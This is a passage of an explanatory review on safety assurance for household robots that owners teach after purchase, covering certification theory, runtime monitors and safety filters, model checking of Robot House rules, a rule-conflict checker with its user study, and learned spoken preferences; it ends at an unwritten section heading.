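# Safety assurance for robots that users teach after delivery

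## How users teach robots, and what safety certification assumes

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a robot's risk of harm is acceptably low in stated conditions of use. The manufacturer normally assembles it before the sale, once engineers have settled how the robot behaves. Some robots do not fit this arrangement because their owners keep changing how they behave. Suppose the owner of a one-armed household robot teaches it to carry a pan of hot soup from the stove to the dinner table. Nobody at the manufacturer has seen this task, and the engineers who assessed the robot knew nothing about the kitchen, the weight of the pan or the high chair beside the route.

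The owner here is doing end-user teaching, the general term for any way a robot's user changes what it does after delivery. Carrying the pan is taught behaviour because it results from this teaching and was not in the robot at its release. Makers have a practical reason to allow such teaching. Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, observe that robots now work in homes, shops and warehouses with very different users and rooms. Engineers who program everything in advance must either limit the robot to one application or foresee every task. *RoboCritics* (2026), which describes a tool for programming robots in plain language, calls foreseeing every task infeasible.

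### Three ways to teach, and how much of the result a person can read

An owner can write explicit rules: when the timer rings, go to the stove, grasp the pan, go to the table, put the pan down. Tools for this offer blocks to stack on a screen, or diagrams of states connected by arrows. *Distill* (2026) explains that such programs are often symbolic, meaning they consist of discrete actions such as moveTo(kitchen) and leave out the continuous movements that get the robot there. A person can read the program line by line. Software can also check it by formal verification, which *Safe-ROS* (2025) defines as assessing whether a description of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. Such a check can show whether the program ever opens the gripper before the robot reaches the table, but not how close the arm swings to the high chair, because the program contains no arm movements.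 A readable program may still be wrong. Ajaykumar and colleagues note that software written by end users contains many errors, and that novices tend to put speed and ease above robustness.

Spoken preferences are less precise. The owner says "go slowly when the pan is full" or "keep away from the baby", and software, now often a large language model, turns the sentence into a program or a setting. The sentence is easy to read, but the translation can introduce mistakes, since "slowly" has to become a number. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes a system that breaks a plan stated in ordinary language into primitive actions and runs it in simulation, so that users can check it before the robot moves. In a user study, the breakdown into primitives increased people's sense of control and transparency, but this result doesn't show whether they caught more hazards. *RoboCritics* uses automatic checks, designed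 with experts, that examine the motion of a generated program and suggest fixes. Both approaches need a program to inspect, and there is none if the sentence goes straight into a neural network that outputs movements.

To teach by demonstration, the owner guides the arm through the movement a few times, and software generalises from the recordings. The result is a policy, a function made of fitted numbers that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The recordings supply positions x of the robot's hand and its velocities ẋ, and the software looks for a function f, with ẋ = f(x), that minimises the average of ‖ẋ − f(x)‖² over all recorded points. Nothing in that average represents the high chair. If the owner steered around it, the recordings contain the detour without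 the reason for it. Safety is therefore only implicit in the demonstrations, as Kumar and colleagues put it, and the learned motion is not guaranteed to avoid obstacles, reach the goal after a push or stay within the arm's speed limits.

Watching the robot succeed does not close this gap, because a robot can complete a task unsafely. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to put a cup of water on a table and is rewarded in training only for getting the cup to the right place. The robot can score well and still spill water over nearby electronics. A sensible person would move the electronics first, but it is hard to write an objective that makes a robot do so.

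How thoroughly anyone can inspect a taught behaviour thus depends mostly on where the robot stores it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, finds that changes stored outside a network's weights, such as a correction expressed in words, are easier to test, reverse and inspect than changes to the weights. It also warns that an explanation can be convincing but wrong, which applies to anything a language model writes about its own work.

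### What certification does with a finished product

Certification is a judgement that deploying a system does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) bases this judgement on claims (which harms the maker considers, and how much risk is tolerable), evidence (analyses, reviews and tests) and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Where the law requires such a judgement before a sale, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, either alone or with an independent body.

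The engineering behind safety certification usually follows the same steps. Engineers first identify hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, such as hot liquid, hot metal, a moving arm, or a child on the floor. They then assess the risk of each hazard, based on how severe and how likely the harm is. If a risk is too high, they reduce it by changing the design or adding a safety function. A safety function is a part of the control system, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Finally, they test the resulting product.

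Safety certification in aviation depends heavily on knowing the product. Certifiers commonly set a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, which Rushby derives as follows. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If hazard analysis has found ten potentially catastrophic conditions in each of ten systems, there are 100 in total. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each may have a rate of about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation requires a count of the potentially catastrophic conditions, which nobody can make for a robot whose owner may add a task next week. A long trial could not replace the missing analysis, since Rushby puts the lowest directly measurable failure rate in software-heavy systems at about 10⁻³.

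In a later paper, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the skeleton of a safety case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The requirement R follows from the system S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. For the household robot, S is the robot as sold, R might be a limit on how hard and how fast it can touch a person, and one of the assumptions might be that it carries nothing hot. An owner who teaches it to carry hot soup changes S and makes that assumption false. The theorem remains true, but it no longer applies to the owner's robot.

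### Why teaching moves part of the work past delivery

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) made this argument for factories, when robots were beginning to work outside cages. A caged robot is easy to certify, because the maker only has to show that the cage keeps people out. A robot that hands parts to a worker has no cage, and the international technical specification for such collaborative robots, then still a draft, assessed safety task by task. Experts identify the hazards of one job that robot and worker share, set values such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance, and adjust the robot, the workplace or the job until the risk is acceptable.

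As Eder and colleagues read the draft, this approach required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be finished before deployment, and assumed that experts could predict and counter every hazardous condition beforehand. Neither holds for a robot that learns new tasks on the spot. The worker whom the assessment was meant to protect now identifies and defines the task and trains the robot to do it. Eder and colleagues conclude that every newly learnt task needs its own assurance, and that some of the task-specific work may have to be done while the robot is in use.

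The teaching session also needs safety assurance. In reinforcement learning, where a robot tries actions and receives a score for each, the robot has to perform undesirable actions to learn that they are undesirable. Eder and colleagues consider this intolerable when a person is standing next to the robot. They suggest restricting the robot to actions that meet the safety requirements, or running the first stage of learning in simulation, though the simulation must model the person and the workplace accurately enough to be trusted.

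Eder and colleagues report no experiment in their position paper, and they acknowledge that it raises more questions than it answers. Their argument also applies only to the evidence tied to a particular task, which is missing on the day of delivery. The maker can test the brakes, motors and emergency stop that day, because they are already complete whatever the owner teaches the robot later. Eder and colleagues themselves qualify the move to run time with "at least in part". For a home, the problem is if anything harder than the one they describe, because a family will not call in an expert to look at a new task, as a factory can.

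### Certification "just in time"

The method they draw on comes from Rushby, who proposed it for adaptive software and called the proposal provocative. If a system had only one configuration, a certifier would check that configuration directly against its requirements. Engineers could therefore automate the check and run it later, once the configuration is known. The check would then have to cover only the configuration about to go into service, not every possible one.

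For a taught robot, the maker would write the safety requirements in a formal language before delivery. One requirement might be that while the gripper holds something hot, the hand must stay below a set speed and at least a set distance from any person. A program would turn these requirements into a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm or stops it when a stated condition fails. The owner could then teach the robot anything. When the robot carried a hot pan, the monitor would check its actual movement against the requirements and block any movement that would violate them, without having to consider everything else the owner might have taught. Rushby suggests that runtime methods of this kind could be more credible than analysis during design. An analyst working in advance must anticipate every future state of the system, whereas software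 that computes safe actions during operation need only consider the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only a short way ahead.

The check has to apply to the robot's own movement, because a safe demonstration does not make the learnt motion safe. Eder and colleagues cite as evidence a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal, in which a robot learnt from a person how to swing a pendulum upright. Copying the person's movement did not work well enough, so the robot had to learn the aim of the task. It then succeeded with a hand motion quite different from the person's, because its grip and hand were different. The less the robot physically resembles its teacher, the more likely such a difference becomes. For example, if an owner carries a pan of soup with two hands, close to the chest, and the robot carries it at the end of one outstretched arm, the demonstration does not show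 how the pan will tilt, and a safety assessment of the owner's movement would not apply to the robot's.

Kumar and colleagues recently built a similar system. It is a safety filter, software that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it would break a stated limit. Before the task begins, the software divides the robot hand's possible positions and velocities into a grid and computes the set of cells from which some permitted acceleration always keeps the hand clear of obstacles and still leads to the goal. During the task, it predicts several times a second where the learned motion will take the hand next, allowing for disturbances. If every predicted cell is in that set, the learned command goes through. If not, the software replaces it with an acceleration from a certified list, choosing one that stays close to the taught path.

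In 300 simulated trials on handwriting motions, with three kinds of learned model, the arm never collided and completed the task in 95.67% of cases. With a competing filter, it collided in 18% and completed the task in 65.67%. The comparison may somewhat favor the new method, because Kumar and colleagues kept the competing filter's published tuning values and 83 of the trials contained no obstacle. In the other trials, the obstacles were stationary. A real arm also avoided a moving obstacle that existed only in software.

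The conditions under which the guarantee holds are more informative than the zero. The computer's model of the room must match the room, and the safety margin must cover whatever the hand is holding, because the calculation treats the hand as a point. An owner who hands the robot a long-handled pan may use up the margin without knowing it exists. The model leaves out the pan's tilt, so soup can spill while every certified condition holds. It also leaves out the robot's joints, and some trials failed because a joint reached its limit. In the version for moving obstacles, the uncertified command may reach the motors if the software finds no certified action in time.

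Just-in-time certification rests on several assumptions. Rushby says the transferred checks must be automatic calculations, not human judgements, which rules out most of what a parent means by "careful with the baby". The models must also be sound. A monitor can enforce only requirements of the form "nothing bad happens", so it cannot enforce "the pan eventually reaches the table" unless the requirement includes a deadline. Some assumptions cannot be checked, such as a limit on the number of faulty sensors, because nobody can count on detecting every fault. Rushby cites a Boeing 777 that pitched up and down near Perth in 2005 after a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, when its software assumed at most one.

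The robot also needs a safe response to an alarm. In 1997, the display software of an American Airlines Airbus treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, which blanked the instruments while the pilots were recovering from a real upset. Freezing in response to an alarm would likewise be unsafe for a household robot holding hot soup above a toddler.

For reasons like these, Rushby does not want run-time methods to replace assurance before deployment, and Eder and colleagues agree. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and proposes continuous assurance cases. Each safety claim would stay linked to its evidence and assumptions, and data from use could strengthen or overturn the claim. The rules for doing that do not exist yet, and the agenda lists them as future work.

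### Predictability and safety

A taught robot is predictable if somebody can tell in advance what it will do, and safe if it stays within acceptable risk. These two properties are easy to confuse. Eder and colleagues list them as separate attributes of dependability, the broader quality of a machine that people can justifiably trust.

A robot can be perfectly predictable and still be dangerous. For example, a machine might repeatedly lift an object from a conveyor belt and hold it for a worker, always in the same order but within arm's reach. The worker knows exactly what comes next, but a small error in timing can still bring the worker's hand into contact with the machine. A home robot that carries soup along the same path at seven every evening is also predictable, but it is dangerous if the soup passes at the height of a toddler's head.

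Conversely, a robot can be unpredictable but harmless. Nobody can tell which toy a light, padded tidying robot will pick up next, but its motors are too weak to hurt anyone. Unpredictability still makes shared work harder. Eder and colleagues argue that when a robot chooses among tasks by context, people need signals they can read without effort, because they plan their own movements around what they expect the robot to do.

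Forms of teaching differ in how predictable they make the robot and whether they limit its arm. A written rule helps the owner predict what the robot will do but doesn't limit the arm's force. A safety filter does limit the arm, but it can make the robot harder to predict because the arm will at some point leave the path the owner taught. Kumar and colleagues' filter returned the arm to the taught path in 93.33% of cases, but the arm's acceleration varied about twelve times as much as with the competing method (0.249 against 0.02 m/s²). Someone standing at the table would see the arm break off a familiar movement and swerve, and wouldn't know why.

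## Rules taught in the Hertfordshire Robot House and checked by software

When an owner teaches a robot by writing rules, the rules form a program that software can check before the robot acts on it. Researchers at Hertfordshire, Liverpool and other British universities have studied how much this checking can establish. They used a real house and a robot that people with no programming experience could teach.

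### The house, the robot and the teaching screen

The Robot House is a three-bedroom suburban house near the University of Hertfordshire, with ordinary furniture and over 60 sensors (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021, *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*). The sensors detect things such as an open fridge door, running water, a kettle in use or someone's weight on the sofa, and ceiling cameras track where people are. Nobody lives there permanently, so researchers can stage a domestic scene and repeat it. The robot is a Care-O-bot 3, which the research institute Fraunhofer IPA designed as a sort of butler. It drives itself around the house and has an arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice.

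A database of rules determines what the robot does next. Each rule lists conditions and actions, and the robot may carry out the actions when all the conditions hold. Conditions can refer to the sensors or to records that the software keeps. *Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the oven has been on for 90 minutes and the robot has not yet reminded the user. The robot goes to the user, says that the oven has been on for a long time, and records the reminder so that it doesn't keep repeating it. Users can also teach the house to recognise an activity, such as preparing a meal, by doing it, and then use that activity as a condition.

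The robot runs only one rule at a time. If the conditions of several rules hold at once, it runs the one with the highest priority. If the priorities are equal, it runs whichever rule the database returns first, and the database does not guarantee an order.

To add a rule, a user opens a program called TEACHME on a laptop and chooses what the robot should do, then when it should do it. For a rule about tea, the user might pick the kitchen entrance as a destination, press "learn it", type the words "The kettle is on, are you making tea?" and press "learn it" again. The next screens offer events in the house and a diary, and the user picks the kettle. TEACHME then shows the whole rule, and a last button adds it to the database. The program writes the database queries and tracks past reminders without showing the user either. Technical staff can set rule priorities through another interface,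 but TEACHME hides them and gives every rule taught through it the same one. Koay and colleagues accept this loss of generality because it makes teaching easier.

The menu limits what users can teach. They can type any words for the robot to speak, but otherwise they choose among actions the robot already has. Whichever rule starts a movement, the robot's navigation software still plans the route and steers around obstacles. This limits taught behaviour and was in place before users taught the robot anything. The Robot House proofs do not cover it because they concern which rule the robot chooses, not how it then moves.

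### Proving properties of the robot's own rules

Even a few dozen readable rules can combine in ways nobody intended. Testing shows only what the robot does in the situations someone thought to test. Model checking, a form of formal verification, covers every situation that can arise in a simplified model.

The verifier first describes the system as a set of states. A state is one combination of values, such as fridge open, sofa empty, robot in the kitchen, tray raised. The model also specifies which states can follow which. The verifier then writes a requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ♦ ("at some time in the future") to ordinary logic. For example:

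□ (fridge open ∧ user not yet told → ♦ robot says "the fridge door is open")

A program called a model checker then explores every state that the model can reach. If some sequence of states breaks the requirement, the program returns that sequence as a counterexample. If it finds none, the requirement holds throughout the model. Large models are difficult to check because each independent yes-or-no value doubles the number of possible combinations. Seventeen such values already allow 131,072.

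In *The fridge door is open* (2014), Dixon, Webster and colleagues manually translated the 31 rules that came with the robot's database into input for the model checker NuSMV. To keep the model small, they left out delays of a minute or less. Sensor readings in the model could change arbitrarily, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open and someone was sitting down to watch television. The model had 130,593 reachable states. Three of the seven properties held, and checking each property took between 6 and 13 seconds.

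| Property | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the user does not know, the robot will go to the living room and say so | False | A rule with higher priority, such as answering the doorbell, may run instead |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge rule | True | No other rule can interrupt this one |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it will get there | False | Another rule may run first or interrupt the trip |
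| The same, once the robot has selected the kitchen rule | False | Another rule may interrupt the trip |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and an hour has passed since the robot last joined in, it will come and suggest watching together | False | Another rule may run first or interrupt this one |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the software then records this | True | No other rule can interrupt the movement |
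| If the robot is on its way to the kitchen and an open fridge needs reporting, it abandons the trip at the next step | True | The fridge rule has the higher priority |

Dixon and colleagues had predicted all seven results from the rules' priorities and from which rules can interrupt which. The four failures therefore result from the design, not from bugs, and some are harmless. Any sensor reading may change at any moment, so in one run that breaks the first property, somebody closes the fridge while the robot is dealing with the doorbell.

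The same priorities can also make the robot break off a medicine reminder when the fridge is open, which looks less harmless. The fridge rule has priority 60, while the five o'clock medicine rule has priority 50 and allows other rules to interrupt it. None of the seven properties covers this case, and a model checker examines only the properties it is given.

### The household inside the proof

Webster, Dixon and colleagues had earlier checked four properties of the same default rules with a different model checker, SPIN, in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014), and all four held. One was that the robot always gets to the kitchen eventually if it believes that the person has sent it there. Dixon and colleagues later found the corresponding property false, and reported that they could not prove any of the properties from the earlier work.

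The two teams shared some members but modelled different households. In the earlier model, only the person's activity varied. The person did one of six things at a time, including nothing, and the doorbell never rang. Only one rule could apply at any moment, so the modellers could leave out priorities and interruptions. The earlier model was larger, with at least 652,573 states, but it described a much simpler household. Any proof about a robot's rules depends on the household the model assumes, and a verifier can prove more by assuming a quiet one.

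Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, tried to model the household more realistically. Their first model simulated a person who chose among the same six options each hour from noon to 9 p.m. They then built three more models from sensor logs of a real person who lived in the Robot House for about four and a half days. The logs recorded 569 starts and ends of activities.

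The first model replayed the log exactly. The whole log was too large for the model checker, so the researchers verified the first 21 hours. In the second model, the simulated person could choose freely among 26 activities. The log showed that people do several things at once, such as sitting in the dining area, eating and taking medicine, so the third model used 133 combinations of activities. The first model needed as few as 45,272 states for one property. The third needed up to 4,587,998, and each property took about 14 minutes to check.

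All four properties held in all four models. If the robot believed the person had sent it to the kitchen, it eventually went there, and the same was true of the sofa. If someone had been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, the robot came and asked about watching together. At 5 p.m. it came to believe medicine was due.

The last of these properties is weaker than it sounds, because the formula that Webster and colleagues checked only requires the robot to believe that medicine is due. It does not require the robot to find the person and speak, or the person to take the medicine. Yet they derive the property from the requirement that the robot remind the person, and later describe the result as showing that it always will. All four properties also assume that every sensor is accurate, so if the sofa sensor sticks, the proof no longer applies to that house.

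Webster and colleagues conclude that each model gives some assurance that the robot is safe for one person to use. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the evidence, since the properties are about obedience, company and medicine, and none limits how fast or how hard the robot may touch anyone. The researchers intended formal proof to be used alongside other methods, and their project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, combined it with simulation and user trials. In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) cite the limits of individual techniques as an obstacle to trust in such robots.

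### Checking again after every lesson

All these proofs cover only the rules that came with the robot. The verified model does not include rules that a user adds later, and repeating the translation by hand after each lesson would be impractical in a home.

*Verification for a Robotic Assistant* describes CRutoN, a program Gainer wrote to translate sets of Care-O-bot rules into NuSMV input because the rules in the Hertfordshire database kept changing. The rules had no defined syntax, so Gainer let users of the program describe new forms of rule, and the program prompts a person only when it cannot resolve an ambiguity. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later published the method in *CRutoN* (2017). With such a translator, a maker could in principle rerun the same proofs each time an owner taught the robot something.

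*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) considers home assistants like the Care-O-bot and notes that somebody or something must assess newly learned behaviour. The robot is out of service during an offline assessment, but an assessment made while it is in use has to be efficient. Waiting ten seconds per property at the end of a lesson would be tolerable. Waiting fourteen minutes, as the more realistic model of the household required, probably would not.

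Koay and colleagues had a different reason for not giving model checking to users. When a property fails, the model checker outputs a long sequence of states, and they saw no good way to explain it to a user who wanted only a simple reminder, such as one about the kettle.

### Four kinds of conflict between rules

They instead chose a static check, which compares the text of the rules without running them or exploring any states. It looks for what they call behaviour interference, where one rule prevents another from running even though the second rule's conditions are met.

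A rule b has the form

b: IF p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ THEN A

where A is a sequence of actions. P(b) stands for the set of its conditions and π(b) for its priority. The whole method depends on one observation. If every condition of b₁ is also a condition of b₂, written P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂), then b₁ is ready to run whenever b₂ is. A rule with fewer conditions applies more often. Koay and colleagues define four relations on this basis.

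| Relation | Conditions | Priorities | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ overrides b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | b₂ never runs |
| b₁ interferes with b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | Whenever b₂ could run, the robot may run b₁ instead |
| b₁ potentially overrides b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | b₂ gives way whenever the extra conditions of b₁ also hold |
| b₁ potentially interferes with b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | When the extra conditions of b₁ also hold, the robot may run either |

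In one example, an existing rule, B24, sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open, with priority 30. Someone adds B37, with priority 10, which sends the robot to the sofa to announce the open fridge if the door is open and the sofa is occupied. B24's only condition is also a condition of B37, so whenever B37 is ready, B24 is ready too and, with its higher priority, overrides B37. The robot therefore never tells the person on the sofa about the fridge, and reading B37 alone would not explain why.

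Now suppose both rules have priority 10. With the fridge open and nobody on the sofa, only B24 is ready, so the robot goes to the kitchen. With someone on the sofa, both rules are ready and the robot may run either. B24 then interferes with B37, which might run every time, sometimes or never, depending on the order in which the database returns the rules. This may confuse the person on the sofa more than a rule that never works, because B37 could pass a test on the first day and fail on the second.

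The definitions also cover an arrangement that the person who added B37 might have wanted. If B37 has priority 30 and B24 has priority 10, the robot goes to the sofa when someone is sitting there and to the kitchen otherwise. The checker would report a conflict because B37 potentially overrides B24, even though B37 is only an exception to a general rule, of the kind people often state. TEACHME cannot express this exception through priorities because it gives all taught rules the same priority.

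The check takes less than a second. If a new rule conflicts with an existing one, TEACHME shows both, points out the conditions they share and offers the user ways to change the rules or ignore the conflict. It shows one conflict at a time. If a pair of rules meets several definitions of conflict, it shows only the most severe.

### Twenty people teach a robot for "Ethel"

To find out whether such warnings help, Koay and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before. Each participant wore a white coat and played a new technician at a fictitious company, Acme Care Robots. After a short training session, their assignment was to set up the robot for Ethel, an imaginary older woman, following a relative's instructions.

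The instructions contained two deliberate conflicts. In part A, the robot was to go to the kitchen and raise its tray whenever the kettle, microwave or fridge showed that Ethel was busy there, and to go to the sofa when she sat down. It was also to ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa whenever the kettle was on, so two rules with the same condition and priority sent it to different places. In part B, the robot was to announce an open fridge door, which was already a reason to go to the kitchen and raise its tray.

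Ten participants had the checker on for part A and off for part B, and the other ten had the reverse. When the checker was off, participants found out about a conflict only by testing the robot and seeing it do the wrong thing. They filled in a questionnaire after each part.

Ten of the questions formed a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, on which 68 is average. TEACHME scored an average of 80.12 with the checker and 78.38 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warnings did not make the system noticeably harder to use.

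Participants also answered two questions about the conflicts on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("yes definitely"). Question 11 was whether the system had helped to resolve inconsistencies in the relative's instructions. The average answer was 3.3 without the checker and 4.0 with it (p < 0.01), and the number of people answering "probably" or "definitely" was 9 without it and 15 with it. Question 12 was whether the system had helped the participant understand how behaviours can interfere with each other. The average was 3.8 without the checker and 4.45 with it (p < 0.05), and the number of positive answers was 14 without it and 19 with it. The order of the two conditions made no evident difference.

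These results are encouraging for a proof of concept, but the effect was uneven. The median change was zero on both questions, so at least half the participants rated the system no higher with the checker on. Many had given it good marks without the checker, perhaps because they could also learn from watching the robot drive to the wrong room.

Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background, which matters because the people who would teach such a robot are mostly carers, relatives and older adults. But comparing 8 people who had programmed robots with 12 who had not could easily miss a moderate difference. The sample also leaned towards people comfortable with robots. Of the 20 participants, 17 had interacted with a robot before, and the participants were either postgraduate students, typically in computer science, or people who had asked to take part in such studies.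 Koay and colleagues call the small sample a major limitation and want larger studies with older adults, including people with dementia, preferably in their own homes.

The study measured outcomes only by questionnaire, so the results show whether people felt the system had helped them, not how many conflicts they resolved. It did not measure injuries or near misses. A third person was in the house throughout because the university required one for safety.

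### Conflicts that the checker misses

Ethel's assignment contains another conflict, which the four definitions do not cover. Suppose she puts the kettle on and sits on the sofa while it boils. One rule, whose only condition is "kettle on", sends the robot to the kitchen. Another rule of equal priority, whose only condition is "sofa occupied", sends it to the sofa. Neither rule's set of conditions contains the other's, so the checker does not report a conflict.

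Any two rules with different conditions can conflict in this way if both sets of conditions hold at once. Warning about every such pair would not help much, since the 31 default rules alone form 465 pairs. Koay and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only a partial analysis and offers less assurance than model checking, which explores combinations of events like this one.

The checker also misses real-world links between conditions that are worded differently. Because it only compares sets of conditions, it treats "between 10 and 11" as unrelated to "in the morning", and "near the sofa" as unrelated to "in the living room". The same problem arises with taught activities. If Saunders and colleagues' system has learned to recognise meal preparation partly by the microwave, a rule about the microwave and a rule about preparing a meal will often be ready to run at the same time, even though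 they share no conditions.

Koay and colleagues propose replacing the comparison of sets with a test of logical implication. If F(b₂) → F(b₁) is always true, where F(b) is the formula for when rule b applies, then b₁ is ready whenever b₂ is. Standard solvers can decide this, and the formulas could then contain "or" and "not", which the present check does not handle. Someone would still have to supply facts such as that 10.30 is in the morning. For an activity that the house has learned from one resident's cooking, another piece of software would have to supply such facts correctly.

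### Harm without a conflict

A rule can be dangerous without conflicting with any other rule. Ethel's assignment implies that she may put something on the robot's tray in the kitchen and that the robot will bring it to her once she sits down. If she puts a mug of tea there, the robot will carry hot liquid through the house. Even a perfect conflict checker would pass this rule, because it does what the user asked.

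Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* lists three failures that would raise legal and ethical questions: the robot spills a hot drink on someone, fails to remind a person to take medicine, or doesn't go to the kitchen when told. Checking rules is useful mainly for failures like the last two, where the robot omits something. If a new rule stops a medicine reminder, nobody may notice until the person is ill, and the Robot House checker could reveal some of these cases within a second. Whether the drink spills depends on the tray, the floor and how the robot brakes, none of which appear in the rules.

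The user's response to a warning can create a risk. If a new rule conflicts with the oven reminder, the user might delete the reminder so that the new rule will work, which also removes a protection against fire. A maker could guard against this by locking a few protective rules and giving them a higher priority than TEACHME gives to anything a user teaches. The checker would then report that the protective rule overrides the new one. The maker would also have to make taught rules interruptible, because the robot's scheduler runs an uninterruptible rule to its end, however urgent the next one is. Nobody tested this arrangement in these studies, but a maker could use it to prove before the sale that taught rules cannot override the protective ones, whatever the user teaches.

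### Programs that a language model drafts

A language model can now draft a robot program from a sentence, so users no longer need to choose conditions from a menu. The static check would also work on such a draft if the draft were written as a rule and used the same names for the same conditions. Even the human-written rules in the Hertfordshire database used inconsistent names, and Gainer had to add a string-matching algorithm to CRutoN to deal with them. If a language model writes "fridge open" in one rule and "refrigerator door ajar" in the next, comparing the sets will not reveal the overlap. Restricting the model to the house's list of sensors would avoid this, but it would bring back something like a menu.

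The motion checks in *RoboCritics* and the simulated runs in *SHRIMP* could in principle reveal an arm that swings too close to a person, which comparing the rules' conditions would not. A conflict check would still be needed, because two programs can each pass a motion check and still send the robot to different rooms when the kettle boils.

Language models will probably also increase the number of rules to check. In Ethel's assignment, a trained participant had to go through several screens to add each rule, and a household that can add one by saying a sentence will probably add more. The number of pairs that might conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. With 31 rules there are 465 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. A computer can still compare them all easily, but TEACHME shows warnings one at a time, and the person who has to decide what to do about each one may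 start pressing "ignore".

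## Household preferences taught by speech

In the Robot House, users could combine only the conditions and actions on TEACHME's menus. A robot that takes spoken instructions has no such menu, so people can ask for things its maker never listed. Whether anyone can predict what the robot will do next depends on what its software stores when someone speaks, and on whether that person can see what was stored.

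### How a sentence becomes a stored preference

In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) built TAACo, a system that learns which chores a person wants to leave to a robot. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For each task, they asked how the robot should respond, why, and whether the answer would change in certain conditions. One person answered, "No, the robot shouldn't ever operate the stove; it is a serious fire hazard."

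The researchers parsed every answer into a record of the task (an action, the wider activity, the objects and the room), the preferred response, and any condition or reason the person gave. The preferred response is one of four: do it now, do it later, remind the user, or do nothing.

| What the person wanted | Task | Condition | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot must never operate the stove | Turning on the stove | None | Do nothing |
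| The robot waters the plants, but only reminds me at weekends | Watering indoor plants | Not the weekend | Do it now |
| | | Weekend | Remind |
| The robot puts the pans away, but not while I sleep | Arranging pots and pans | User awake | Do it now |
| | | User asleep | Do it later |

TAACo then has to choose a response for tasks that nobody mentioned. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, rates from 1 to 10 how well abstract descriptions fit each part of a new task, for example whether drilling into a wall can cause major damage if done imprecisely. A small neural network, trained only on this person's records, takes these ratings and eight yes-or-no facts about the household, such as whether the user is asleep. It computes Φ(t, s) = φ, where t is the task, s is the state of the household and φ is one of the four responses.

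The person who ruled out the stove probably believes they have set a permanent rule. TAACo stores the instruction only as a training example, with the response "do nothing" and an empty condition. The program doesn't look up the instruction before the robot acts. If the next task is to boil water for pasta, the network estimates an answer from all the examples together, and the stove example only shifts the estimate towards "do nothing".

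With 40 examples from a person, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of new tasks. In 9% of cases, it would have gone ahead with a task that the person wanted to prevent or only be reminded of. In a home with the same mix of tasks, a robot that considered 20 of them a day would make this error nearly twice a day. Most of TAACo's other errors were tasks it wrongly skipped, which is a better kind of error. Both systems that Patel and Chernova compared it with erred mostly by doing tasks they shouldn't have.

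Some of the failures would be hard for a user to foresee. One person did not want the robot to touch their pet, but the training examples included neither of the two pet-grooming tasks, so the network had no example of that objection. GPT-4 also labeled a pot as something that "involves an open flame", so the robot would not have put the pots away. When Patel and Chernova trained the network without people's explanations, its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.4%, so a user helps the robot by adding a reason such as "because it's a fire hazard".

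Explicit rules would be easier to predict, but people would need many of them. Patel and Chernova calculate that the preferences they collected would take 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios. A rule-based program that learned from the same 40 examples was right in about 46% of cases, mostly because it defaulted to doing the task when no rule applied.

A maker could still treat prohibitions differently from other preferences by also storing "never the stove" as a rule that blocks every task with the stove among its objects. That rule would be predictable but too broad, since it would also stop the robot pouring oil into a pan on the stove, a job the robot should do according to the same interviews. TAACo's description of a task cannot distinguish this job from prohibited uses of the stove, because it lists the stove as an object without recording what the robot does with it.

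TAACo can run after the robot's planner as a filter that only allows, postpones or drops tasks the planner proposes. In that setup, the maker knows in advance that teaching TAACo will not give the robot any new movement.

### Thirty-nine behaviours from one video

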